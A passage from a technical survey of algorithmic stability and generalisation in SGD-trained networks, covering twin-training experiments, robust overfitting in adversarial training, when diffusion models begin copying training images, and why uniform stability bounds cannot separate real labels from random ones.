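The rapid overfitting in the second epoch may also depend on an unusually rich class of models. Vansover-Hager and colleagues ask whether it can occur when uniform convergence holds, for instance in linear prediction with small weights and a Lipschitz loss, which includes support vector machines with the hinge loss. Their construction cannot answer this because it needs a model with a large generalisation gap, which uniform convergence rules out.

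In linear regression, extra epochs can clearly reduce test loss. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that for large n the excess test loss after one pass is at least a constant times κσ²d/n, whatever the step-size schedule, where σ² is the noise in the labels and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature of the loss to the smallest. With enough passes and a suitable schedule, the excess falls to about σ²d/(2n), which doesn't depend on κ and is the best rate any method can guarantee. Extra passes can therefore help more when the inputs vary more unevenly across directions, because κ is then larger.

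## Do real networks follow the predicted pattern?

Theorists designed the worst-case losses to make SGD unstable, so we can learn little from them about ordinary networks and data. A more direct test is to train the same network on two datasets that differ in one example, which is the comparison used in the proofs. Hardt and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced the stability bounds for SGD.

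### Training twins

They removed a random example from the training set and called the remaining examples S. To make S′, they replaced a random element of S with the removed example. They then trained two copies of a network, one on S and one on S′, using the same random seed so that both runs had the same starting weights and order of examples. They recorded the distance between the two sets of weights, layer by layer, every 100 steps, and the training and test errors once per epoch.

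They repeated the experiment with four kinds of network:

- LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST
- a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10
- AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on the photographs of ImageNet
- an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts the next word, on the 929,000 training words of the Penn Treebank.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used constant step sizes and none of the common remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay or training on altered copies of the images. The network still reached a test error below 20%. In the ImageNet experiments, AlexNet did not perform reasonably without such remedies, so those results are harder to interpret.

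Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. This held for classification error and for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The pattern was clearest on CIFAR-10, in runs of up to 60 epochs. It agrees with the convex bound, which is proportional to the sum of the step sizes. But a run with half the step size has also learned less by the same epoch. In the mean-estimation problem, halving η roughly halves the gap early in training for this reason, but makes no difference after long training. The result therefore supports a link between the gap and total step length, but doesn't show that smaller steps give a smaller gap once the training loss is equally low.

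The distance between the twins grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps. For non-convex losses and constant step sizes, the theory allows exponential growth, so Hardt and colleagues called their bounds pessimistic. The distance and the generalisation gap also tended to rise together. The theory did not guarantee this, because a small distance is sufficient but not necessary for stability. However, both quantities increase during training, so they would appear related even if one did not cause the other.

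Another experiment supports the burn-in argument, which relies on SGD usually making some progress before it reaches the swapped example. On ImageNet, the two networks separated much further when the swapped example came at the start of each epoch than at the end. The size of AlexNet affected the gap much less than the step size did, which is at least compatible with bounds that don't depend on the number of parameters.

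### Does the distance shrink with more data?

The twin experiments varied training time and step size but not n, so they did not test the dilution claim. Karp (2020), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of SGD in Deep Learning*, varied n from 15,000 to 50,000. She trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset size, she drew 40 pairs of training sets that differed in one example. Every network trained for 100,000 steps regardless of n, so longer training on larger datasets could not mask any dilution.

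Uniform stability covers every possible dataset and test example, which no experiment can check, so Karp measured the largest change in cross-entropy over 10,000 test images and all 40 pairs. She first tried this on logistic regression, using 800 to 12,800 MNIST digits. The gap, the largest change in loss and the distance between the weights all fell slightly faster than 1/n, consistent with the theory.

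The neural networks behaved differently. The percentages below come from the power laws that she fitted to the largest value at each dataset size.

| Training setup | Fall in the gap from n = 15,000 to 50,000 | Fall in the largest change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no momentum | 19% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, no momentum | 44% | none |
| CIFAR-10, momentum 0.9 | 34% | 19% |
| A quantity proportional to 1/n | 70% | 70% |

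The gap shrank with more data, though much more slowly than 1/n. The distance between the twins' weights did not shrink enough to explain the gap's decrease, and over some ranges of n it grew. Larger datasets also led to longer weight vectors. Dividing the distance by the length of these vectors removed most of the growth but left no substantial decrease.

Karp's test is stricter than the definition of uniform stability in one respect. The definition averages the loss over SGD's random choices before comparing two datasets, but Karp fixed the random seed because she wanted guarantees that hold for nearly every run. If swapping one training example sends individual runs into different valleys of the loss surface, their losses can change a lot even when the average over seeds hardly changes. The largest change over 10,000 images also depends on the most sensitive image, and cross-entropy has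 no upper limit, so one image can make that change very large.

Dilution can still hold on average, because the replace-one identity implies that the average effect of a swap on the swapped example's loss must shrink whenever the expected gap does. The experiments do count against the usual method of proof, which shows that the weights stay close and then multiplies their distance by L.

### How can distant networks make similar predictions?

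Multiplying by L assumes that every movement of the weights changes the loss at the fastest possible rate. In an overparameterised network, many movements barely change the loss. For example, if a model with two weights predicts w₁w₂x for an input x, the weights (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1) all give the same predictions.

The first two points are 1.12 apart, and the predictions change by at most 12.5% along the straight line between them. The line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), where the model predicts zero for every input. The two points in each pair make identical predictions, but only the first pair lies in one connected region of good models.

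Karp looked for such regions by mixing the twins' weights in various proportions and measuring the accuracy of the mixtures. On SVHN, accuracy did not fall anywhere between the twins, so they had drifted apart within one broad region. On CIFAR-10, it fell slightly without momentum and sharply with it. Non-convexity is therefore not the only reason distance is a poor guide to predictions. She suggests that a convex loss with a broad, nearly flat base could cause the same problem and would be easier to study.

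Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can make mistakes on different images. The loss on some test images could therefore change greatly while overall accuracy stayed the same.

### Do larger steps always widen the gap?

The stability bounds increase with the step size, but the convex theorem covers only steps of at most 2/β, and efficient training of neural networks often uses longer ones. At those step sizes, gradient descent also cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum.

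Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, a full-batch gradient step with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest curvature is at most 2/η. A step size of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200, while a step size of 0.5 allows only up to 4.

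In the conference tutorial *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) train a two-layer network of 1,000 units on 30 noisy data points. The network can fit every point exactly, and the training objective contains no penalty for doing so. Its output is a curve made of straight segments. With full-batch gradient descent and step sizes from 0.01 to 0.5, larger steps produced simpler curves with fewer segments.

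They explain this with a 2024 theorem of Qiao and others for networks with one input and squared loss. If the curvature at the trained weights is at most 2/η, then the fitted function f satisfies

∫|f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ a term of order 1/η + a term that does not depend on η,

where g(x) is a weight that depends on where the data lie. The integral measures how much the curve bends. A curve through every noisy point has to bend sharply and often, so gradient descent could settle on it only with extremely small steps. For functions that satisfy the limit, the generalisation gap is of order n^(−2/5) in the interior of the data's range. The weight g is close to zero near the edges, where the theorem gives almost no control.

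This doesn't contradict the twin experiments. Hardt and colleagues compared runs at the same epoch, when the run with larger steps had gone further, whereas Wu and colleagues compared the functions that training eventually finds. Training with a larger step size fits the data sooner, which widens the gap at any given step, but it also rules out some of the solutions with the largest gaps. Stability bounds capture only the first effect, because they depend on the distance between two runs and don't account for which minima the runs can reach.

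The second effect has limits. In the tutorial's experiments, test error fell and then rose as the step size increased. With the logistic loss, low curvature no longer guarantees a small gap, and with many input dimensions the guarantee requires far more data (the curse of dimensionality). Curvature can also differ between sets of weights that compute the same function. In the two-weight model, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has a largest curvature of 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both points make the same predictions. With η = 0.1, gradient descent could settle at the first point but not at the second.

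### Longer adversarial training makes classifiers less robust

Longer training often does no harm to ordinary image classifiers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, note that these classifiers' test performance tends to improve throughout training, so the last saved version is usually the best. They found that longer training did harm test performance in adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs.

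At each step of adversarial training, an attack alters the training images within a set limit to maximise the loss, and SGD then updates the network on the altered images. The robust test error is the share of test images the network misclassifies under a similar attack. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues allowed the attack to change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range. Robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The robust training loss kept falling throughout.

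| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

This deterioration, known as robust overfitting, had distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, a leading method at the time, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, but that result used a network from partway through training. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping did as well as TRADES. Rice and colleagues could also choose the stopping point without the test set, by holding back 1,000 training images. A smaller network stopped this way reached 46.9% robust error, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

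Other remedies worked less well. On that smaller network, the best setting of weight decay still left a final error of 55.2%, and two methods of altering the training images left about 49%. Smoother step-size schedules only smoothed the rise. Wider networks reached lower robust errors, but they too got worse with further training. (Wider networks also traced the "double descent" curve, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow.)

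Robust error began to rise after the step size had dropped, when the stability bound was growing more slowly than before. A simple stability explanation does not fit this timing well. One possible reason for the rise is that smaller steps let training settle in sharper minima, as in the argument about large steps.

### The kink that an attack creates

Most attempts to explain robust overfitting through stability begin with the fact that an attack makes the loss non-smooth. For example, a linear classifier might score an image by wᵀx, where a higher score favours the correct label. An attack that can change every pixel by up to r lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so when a weight goes from positive to negative, the most damaging change to its pixel flips from −r to r and the gradient of the attacked score with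 respect to that weight jumps by 2r.

For losses with kinks, Bassily and colleagues had already proved that the distance between two runs can grow as η√T whatever the size of the dataset. But their bound is the same for a mild attack as for a severe one. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, derived a bound that depends on the attack. Suppose the ordinary loss is smooth, and its gradient changes by at most L_z per unit of change in the input. Then the gradients of the adversarial loss at two models v and w differ by at most

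β‖v − w‖ + 2L_z·r.

If the adversarial loss is also convex, a step on a shared example can therefore push the runs apart by up to 2ηL_z·r. Adding these pushes to the usual ones from the swapped example gives

gap ≤ (2L²/n + 2L·L_z·r) × (sum of the step sizes).

When r = 0, this is the ordinary convex bound. The new term grows with training time and the strength of the attack, and does not shrink with more data. For L = L_z = 1, r = 8/255 and 50,000 examples, the new term is about 1,600 times as large as the old one. At a step size of 0.01, the bound passes 1 after about 1,600 steps, or about a thirtieth of an epoch.

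The bound therefore correctly predicts that generalisation error rises with training time, but it predicts almost no benefit from more data, whereas experiments suggest a larger one. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, severe robust overfitting disappeared. Robust error still fluctuated between epochs, so it averaged 47.1% at the end of training, but choosing a good epoch brought it down to 40.2%, the lowest of any remedy they tried. Xiao and colleagues proved an upper bound for a convex loss, which is consistent with such an improvement but cannot explain it.

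Later work has tried to bring the data back in or remove the kink. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) uses on-average stability to obtain bounds that contain information about the data distribution, for both convex and non-convex losses. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) changes the training algorithm instead. It uses the Moreau envelope, which replaces the loss at w by the smallest value of

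loss(v) + ‖v − w‖²/(2p)

over all v, where p sets the amount of smoothing. The quadratic term makes the inner search for v strongly convex if p is small enough, while the outer loss, as a function of w, becomes smooth. The method reduced robust overfitting in practice, which is better evidence that non-smoothness contributes to the problem than a bound alone could provide.

### When do image generators start to copy?

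Longer training also harms diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Training adds noise to real images and teaches a network to predict that noise. The predictions are used to compute the score, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable. For a finite training set, a model that learned the score with the lowest possible training loss would generate only copies of its training images.

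Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when copying begins. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale images. The main network had 4 million parameters. Training used SGD with momentum, a constant step size and batches of up to 512 images, and runs lasted between 2 million and 11 million steps.

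At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images.

Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. A model trained on 1,024 images produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million, 47% of the images it generated were copies.

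These figures also imply a minimum useful dataset size of about 330 images. Below that, 300n is less than 100,000, so the model starts copying before its images are good. With more images, the model produces good new images for a period that grows linearly with n.

The losses followed the same rule. Training and test loss fell together at first, then test loss rose while training loss kept falling. When Bonnaire and colleagues plotted the losses against T/n, the two separated at about the same point across datasets. This happened somewhat before the first copies appeared, because a model has to overfit for a while before its images are close enough to training images to count as copies. With 32,768 training images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

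Doubling a network's width halved both the training time it needed to generate good images and the training time before it started copying its training images, at least for networks of 1 to 16 million parameters. If the dataset is large enough relative to the network, copying should never begin, because the network cannot represent the score that would produce it.

### Why copying takes time proportional to n

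The explanation generalises the mean-estimation problem. In a model whose output is linear in its weights, with a squared loss, each independent direction in weight space behaves like that problem, but at its own speed. After T steps, training has learned a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)^T

of what there is to learn in a direction with curvature λ. Directions that capture what many faces have in common have a curvature that hardly depends on n, so the time to learn them doesn't depend on n either. A direction that captures the details of one training image has a curvature of a/n for some constant a, because that image has weight 1/n in the loss. The fraction learned is then about 1 − exp(−aηT/n), which depends on T and n only through T/n. Doubling the dataset doubles the time needed to memorise each image.

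Bonnaire and colleagues derived this separation for a two-layer network with random, fixed weights in the first layer, trained on Gaussian data. When the network has many more parameters than examples, the curvatures fall into two separate groups. The large curvatures do not depend on n. The small ones control overfitting and give a memorisation time proportional to n.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently reached the same rule for a broader family of kernel methods. At a low noise level σ, the score of the training set points towards each training image in a small region around it. They calculated that the average curvature in the directions needed to learn one such region is of order σ^ν/n, where ν depends on the kernel, so the time to memorise is at least of order n/σ^ν. Their simulations of small networks followed this scaling, including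 networks whose features changed during training, which the theory does not cover.

### Is repetition the cause?

A simpler explanation would be that a model starts to copy an image after being trained on it a certain number of times. The main CelebA results do not rule this out. With batches of 512, 300n steps are about 154,000 passes over the data for every n of at least 512, so each image is repeated the same number of times before copying starts.

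Bonnaire and colleagues therefore trained models with full batches, in which every step uses every image once. After the same number of steps, all models had seen each of their images equally often, yet copying still began later for larger datasets, in proportion to n. Going from 128 to 512 images roughly quadrupled the number of times a model saw each image before copying began. This range is narrow, and they did not run the full-batch test on larger sets of faces. They found the same rule when they trained a different kind of network with full batches of 128 to 4,096 points drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clusters. Favero and colleagues likewise found that the number of steps before memorisation hardly changed between small batches and full batches.

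The convex stability bound has the same form, since it is proportional to ηT/n whatever the batch size. Of the experiments described here, those on diffusion models come closest to the predicted dependence on both n and T. Agreement in the form of the dependence does not make the bound numerically tight, though.

### Replications and limits

Favero and colleagues tested networks that were much larger relative to the data. They trained a network of about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and it began to copy training images after a time roughly proportional to n. By the end of training, copies made up between 1% and 100% of its output, with the lowest share for the largest dataset. When they stopped training on 16,384 images at the onset of memorisation, the FID was 5.4 and none of the generated images were copies. The FID got worse with further training. They found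 the same proportionality when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and when training a 165-million-parameter diffusion model for text.

They also ran a more drastic version of the twin experiment, in which the two datasets shared no images. Each model trained on its own 2,048 CelebA faces, and both then generated images from the same initial noise. Before memorisation began, the two models produced nearly identical faces, so even replacing every training example made little difference to their output. Afterwards their outputs diverged, each moving towards its own model's training set.

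Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on strings from an artificial grammar whose rules took about 4,096 examples to learn. With 256 strings, the model produced valid output only once it had begun to copy. With 16,384, it learned nearly all the rules well before copying began. Early stopping prevents memorisation in both cases, but with too little data the model has learned only some of the rules when training stops.

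The constant of 300 steps per image applies to only one setup. In the experiments with Gaussian clusters, models trained with Adam, the optimiser most practitioners use for diffusion models, reached both stages in far fewer steps, although the memorisation time remained proportional to n. The rule also assumes that every training image appears once. An image that occurs 100 times has weight 100/n in the loss, so by the same reasoning a model should begin to copy it about 100 times sooner.

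## Why can the bound not tell real labels from random ones?

A uniform stability bound must hold for every dataset, including one with random labels, so it cannot be smaller than the generalisation gap on random labels. Nobody can predict random labels on new images, so a network that fits them on its training images must have a large gap. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary image classifiers easily fit random labels.

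### The same recipe on meaningless labels

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" compared training on true and random labels using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images split equally among ten classes. For the random labels, each image was given a class drawn at random, which stayed fixed throughout training. The networks were a small Inception (a convolutional network), a small AlexNet, and two fully connected networks, with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. Each had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters. SGD used the same settings for true and random labels, with momentum of 0.9 and a step size that shrank by 5% per epoch. The accuracies below come from runs without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

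| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100% | 82.0% | 100% | 10.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels without retuning, and its test accuracy was 0.11%. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of pure noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

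The networks had enough parameters to fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each, which comes to about 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images. Surprisingly, SGD found such a fit with its usual settings. With weight decay on, Inception and the plain networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, although AlexNet failed to converge.

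### What follows for uniform stability

With ten balanced classes, a network that fits random labels perfectly has a training error of 0 and an expected test error of 0.9. The expected gap of 0.9 cannot exceed ε, so ε must be at least 0.9 for that network, recipe, dataset size and training time. The same ε applies to real labels. Inception's gap on real labels was only 0.14, but the tightest upper limit that uniform stability could place on its test error is 0.9, the error rate of random guessing.

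The argument also works for cross-entropy, the loss that SGD was minimising. No model can have an expected cross-entropy below ln 10, or about 2.3, when labels are drawn uniformly at random from ten classes, so the generalisation gap is at least about 2.3 once the training loss is close to zero.

A better proof cannot give a smaller bound, because ε itself is this large. ε might be smaller if only correctly labelled images counted as possible examples, which would exclude random labels. But the proofs for SGD might still give the same bound, because the only properties of the examples they use are L and β, and correct labels do not guarantee smaller values of either.

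The worst-case bound for mean estimation has a mild version of the same defect. For numbers between −1 and 1, the bound does not depend on their variance σ², so when they vary little (σ² = 0.01), it is 400 times the expected gap.

On-average stability does depend on the data. It equals the size of the expected generalisation gap, so it is about 0.14 for Inception on real labels and 0.9 on random ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this weaker notion of stability takes the data into account, but note that researchers had found it hard to use.

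### Do random labels simply need more steps?

Stability bounds rise with training time, so they can be larger for random labels, which take a little longer to fit than real ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* describes the slowdown as a small constant factor, and *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 1.5 to 3.5 times.

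Suppose the bound is proportional to T and random labels take 3.5 times as many steps as real ones. If the bound were 0.9 at the end of training on random labels, it would be 0.26 at the end of training on real ones. That would be a useful guarantee, although the 3.5-fold difference is smaller than the one for Inception, whose gap was about six times larger on random labels than on real ones. For the network with one hidden layer, the gaps differ by a factor of only 1.8, which a slowdown in this range could account for.

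The shrinking steps weaken the reply, because the convex bound depends on the sum of the step sizes. If real labels took 10 epochs and random ones 35, the longer run would have only 2.1 times the total step length, and the bound for the shorter run would be at least 0.43. (A bound that grows exponentially with T could cover any difference, but it would be useless soon afterwards.)

It is fairer to compare the two networks after the same number of training steps. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues saw no benefit from stopping early, so test accuracy on real labels did not noticeably fall with further training. Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap on real labels stays near 0.14, while any valid uniform bound must be at least 0.9. On ImageNet without regularisation, test accuracy on real labels fell from a peak of 63.2% to 59.8% with further training, a small loss compared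 with the gap of 95 percentage points on random labels. The difference in T therefore does not explain why the gap on real labels stays small.

### Making stability depend on the data

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the worst case with an average over the actual distribution and included the starting point. For smooth convex losses and step sizes of c/√t, their bound on ε is, up to constants,

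√(c × excess test loss at the start) × T^(1/4)/n + cV√T/n,

where V² limits the variance of the single-example gradients. The uniform bound for the same steps is 4cL²√T/n. The new bound is smaller if training starts from a good model and the gradients agree with one another. If the starting model already has zero loss and the gradients have no variance, SGD never moves and is perfectly stable.

Their non-convex bound, which uses the curvature near the starting point instead of β, also falls if the trained model has a low test loss. For a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST, it was roughly ten times smaller than the uniform bound, and smaller still when training started from a partly trained network. But the run broke the theorem's conditions. They used c = 0.001, while the theorem allows at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a run of 1,000 steps with their estimated β of 1,692. The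 comparison therefore shows how the two formulas behave, but it does not provide a guarantee for that network.

The theorems also cover only a single pass over the data, whereas networks need several passes to fit random labels. A randomly initialised network has about the same loss on true labels as on random ones, and probably about the same curvature, so these quantities do little to distinguish the two cases. The trained model's test loss does differ, but a bound that includes it is partly circular.

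Gradient variance during training is a more promising way to separate real labels from random ones. *Generalization Error Bounds with Probabilistic Guarantee for SGD in Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) derives a bound that contains this variance. In its three experiments, variance over the last training steps rose consistently with the share of random labels. This shows that a quantity in the bound moves in the right direction, but not that the bound is close to the generalisation gap.

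Another approach, in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025), combines stability with a measure of complexity. It requires a whole data-dependent set of models to be stable, and measures complexity using features of that set such as its intrinsic dimension. Its stability result for SGD adapts the theorem by Hardt and colleagues, so any difference between real and random labels would probably have to come from the complexity measure.

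### Examples that help one another

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, argue that agreement between examples' gradients, which they call coherence, makes training stable. A gradient step follows the average of the examples' gradients, so when many examples push the parameters the same way, their pushes add up and removing one example makes little difference. If only one example supports a direction, removing that example removes the push in that direction.

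They illustrate this with two tiny datasets for a linear model with squared loss. In the "real" dataset, each example has a private feature that no other example shares and a common feature that predicts every label. In the "random" dataset, the common feature is always zero. There are four training examples and one test example, and all weights start at zero.

On the real dataset, all four examples increase the common weight, so it grows four times as fast as each private weight. Training ends when the common weight and each private weight add up to 1, at 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. The model's output on the fifth example is off by 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.02. On the random dataset, each private weight grows to 1, and the fifth example's loss stays at 0.5.

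Now we replace one of the first four examples with the fifth. The fifth example's loss falls from 0.02 to 0 on the real dataset and from 0.5 to 0 on the random one. By the replace-one identity, these differences are the generalisation gaps. With n training examples, the real gap is 1/(2(n + 1)²), while the random gap stays at 0.5. More data reduces the influence of an example only if the model can learn the same thing from the other examples.

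The toy model exaggerates how much longer random labels take to fit. It needs n + 1 times as many steps to fit the random dataset as the real one, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks needed at most about 3.5 times as many. The networks' gradients must have been far less independent than the toy model's, even with random labels.

To measure coherence, Chatterjee and Zielinski use

α = (squared length of the average gradient)/(average squared length of the gradients).

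If m examples have gradients at right angles, α is 1/m, so mα is 1. In general, mα is roughly the number of examples that a typical example helps, including itself. In the toy problem, mα is 2.5 for the real data and 1 for the random data.

They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on images of pure noise, and measured coherence on 50,000 examples. On real images mα peaked at about 40, and it stayed near 20 while most of the learning took place. On noise it usually stayed below 5. The results for AlexNet were less clear. Its mα also reached 40 on noise, though the peak on real images was more than twice as high. In the first layer, mα on noise was close to 1, which fits the theory, but they looked at single layers only after finding that the overall value on noise was high.

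Chatterjee and Zielinski's theorem turns coherence into a stability bound by multiplying each step's contribution by √(2(1 − α)). This factor is nearly the same for real and random labels. With 50,000 examples, an mα of 40 gives an α of 0.0008 and an mα of 5 gives 0.0001, so the factors differ by only about 0.035%. They describe their bound as extremely loose and useful only qualitatively.

Their best evidence comes from changing the training algorithm. They split each batch into three groups of 256 images, computed the average gradient of each group, and updated each parameter using the median of the three averages. A gradient component that comes from a single image tends to affect only one group's average, so the median removes much of it.

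When half the training images were noise, ordinary SGD fitted both the real images and the noise, and had a generalisation gap of 77.1 percentage points. The median version learned the real images but not the noise, and its gap was 25.9 points. On pure noise it learned nothing. This is good evidence that SGD memorises noise through directions that few examples support. On unaltered ImageNet, however, the median version reduced the gap only from 47.2 to 43.3 points.

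### What should a bound be allowed to use?

In their 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues turned the experiment into a general test. A measure that takes the same value on natural and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation. Uniform stability fails this test, and so do the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of the whole class of networks, since both reflect how well the class can fit arbitrary labels.

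One response was to base the bound on the trained network instead, for example on the size of its weights. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter checked two such bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST with one image per step. As n grew, test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, 256 times as much data would make the error about 11 times smaller and the bounds at least 43 times larger. A bound that rises with n cannot explain why more data helps, though these two behaved better with larger batches.

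*Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2021) proves a limit on any bound that uses only the trained model, n and the confidence level, assuming that doubling n never worsens the bound by more than a constant factor. The result applies to linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the algorithm picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

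The proof compares two sources of data. The first produces a new input every time, and the model predicts well even though it has fitted the noise in its training labels. The second draws inputs from a finite list not much longer than the training set, so new examples often repeat training inputs, and on those the model reproduces the noise it memorised. Merging repeated inputs and adjusting the noise to match makes the two sources produce the same distribution of trained models. A bound that holds for the second source must be large, so it must often be large for the first too, even though the true excess test loss there shrinks to zero. A tighter bound would have to use information about where the data came from.

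*The paper that killed deep learning theory* presents the 2016 experiment as the end of a period when researchers expected to find some sense in which practical networks were simple. The essayist concedes that the title exaggerates. One commenter objected that newer theories already reproduce some generalisation on simple tasks, and that partial theories can lead to complete ones. The essayist replied that theory deserved more investment, but not in its classical form.

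Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees that the experiment called for new theory at all, and points to bounds that are decades old. Suppose one assigns each possible model a probability P before seeing the data. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A model that takes C bits to describe can have a P of about 2^(−C). Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the last term 1.07 and the bound vacuous. If a model that fitted the real labels took only 4,000 bits, the term would be 0.17 with δ = 0.05. The bound can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones, because real labels have patterns that allow a shorter description. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and others that bounds the error of a network with millions of parameters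 on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. This does not contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem, which shows only that such bounds must sometimes be loose.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that a tight bound of this kind explains much. When they tested the compression method, the compressed network had a large training error, which grew with n until it tracked the test error. The complexity term barely changed with n. The bound was close to the test error mainly because the compressed network fitted its training data badly, whereas the original networks fitted theirs almost perfectly.

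They also found that many measures of trained networks are sensitive to training settings. For ResNet-50 on images of clothing, switching the optimiser from SGD to Adam at the same step size changed one common measure of weight size from about 100,000 to about 0.1, with little effect on test error. With Adam, a tenfold change in step size reversed the direction in which this measure moved as the share of random labels grew.

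The bound that did best in their tests uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. It could tell real labels from random ones, rising smoothly with the share of random labels, and it ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty. But they calculated it from an approximation to very wide networks that leaves out the optimiser, the step size and the number of steps, so it cannot predict whether longer training will widen the generalisation gap.

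## Why can test error keep falling after the training data are fitted?

Most of the stability bounds above grow by the same amount with every training step, however well the model already fits its data. One exception is the momentum bound of Lei, Wang and Yuan. It grows less per step once the training loss is low, because examples the model fits well have small gradients. Bounds of this kind grow much more slowly with training time. They explain why long training may do little harm, but not why it sometimes helps.

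### Steps on fitted examples add little

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had already replaced the worst-case gradient length L with √(2β × loss), the limit for a nonnegative β-smooth loss. If the loss is also convex and the steps are at most 2/β, the average distance between two SGD runs that differ in one example is at most

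(2√(2β)/n) × (sum over the steps of η × √training loss).

Hardt and colleagues proved a bound that includes 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes. If the training loss at step t falls as 1/t, the new bound after T steps grows as √T instead of T.

A low training loss also makes a given distance matter less, because a smooth, nonnegative loss is nearly flat near zero. Lei and Ying combined the two effects. If some model has zero test loss, SGD with a constant step size η reaches a test loss of order 1/n after about n steps, compared with 1/√n at best under the older bound. If training continues to T steps, their guarantee is of order 1/(ηT) + (1 + T/n)/n, so it becomes useless only when the number of epochs approaches n. If the best possible test loss is above zero, as with noisy labels, the guarantee is again of order 1/√n and requires smaller steps.

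### Logistic loss on separable data

The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, allows a better bound. It equals ln(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the model's score for the correct label and is positive when the prediction is right. The magnitude of its slope with respect to a is never greater than the loss. For a linear model with inputs of length at most 1, the length of the gradient is therefore bounded by the loss itself, not just by its square root.

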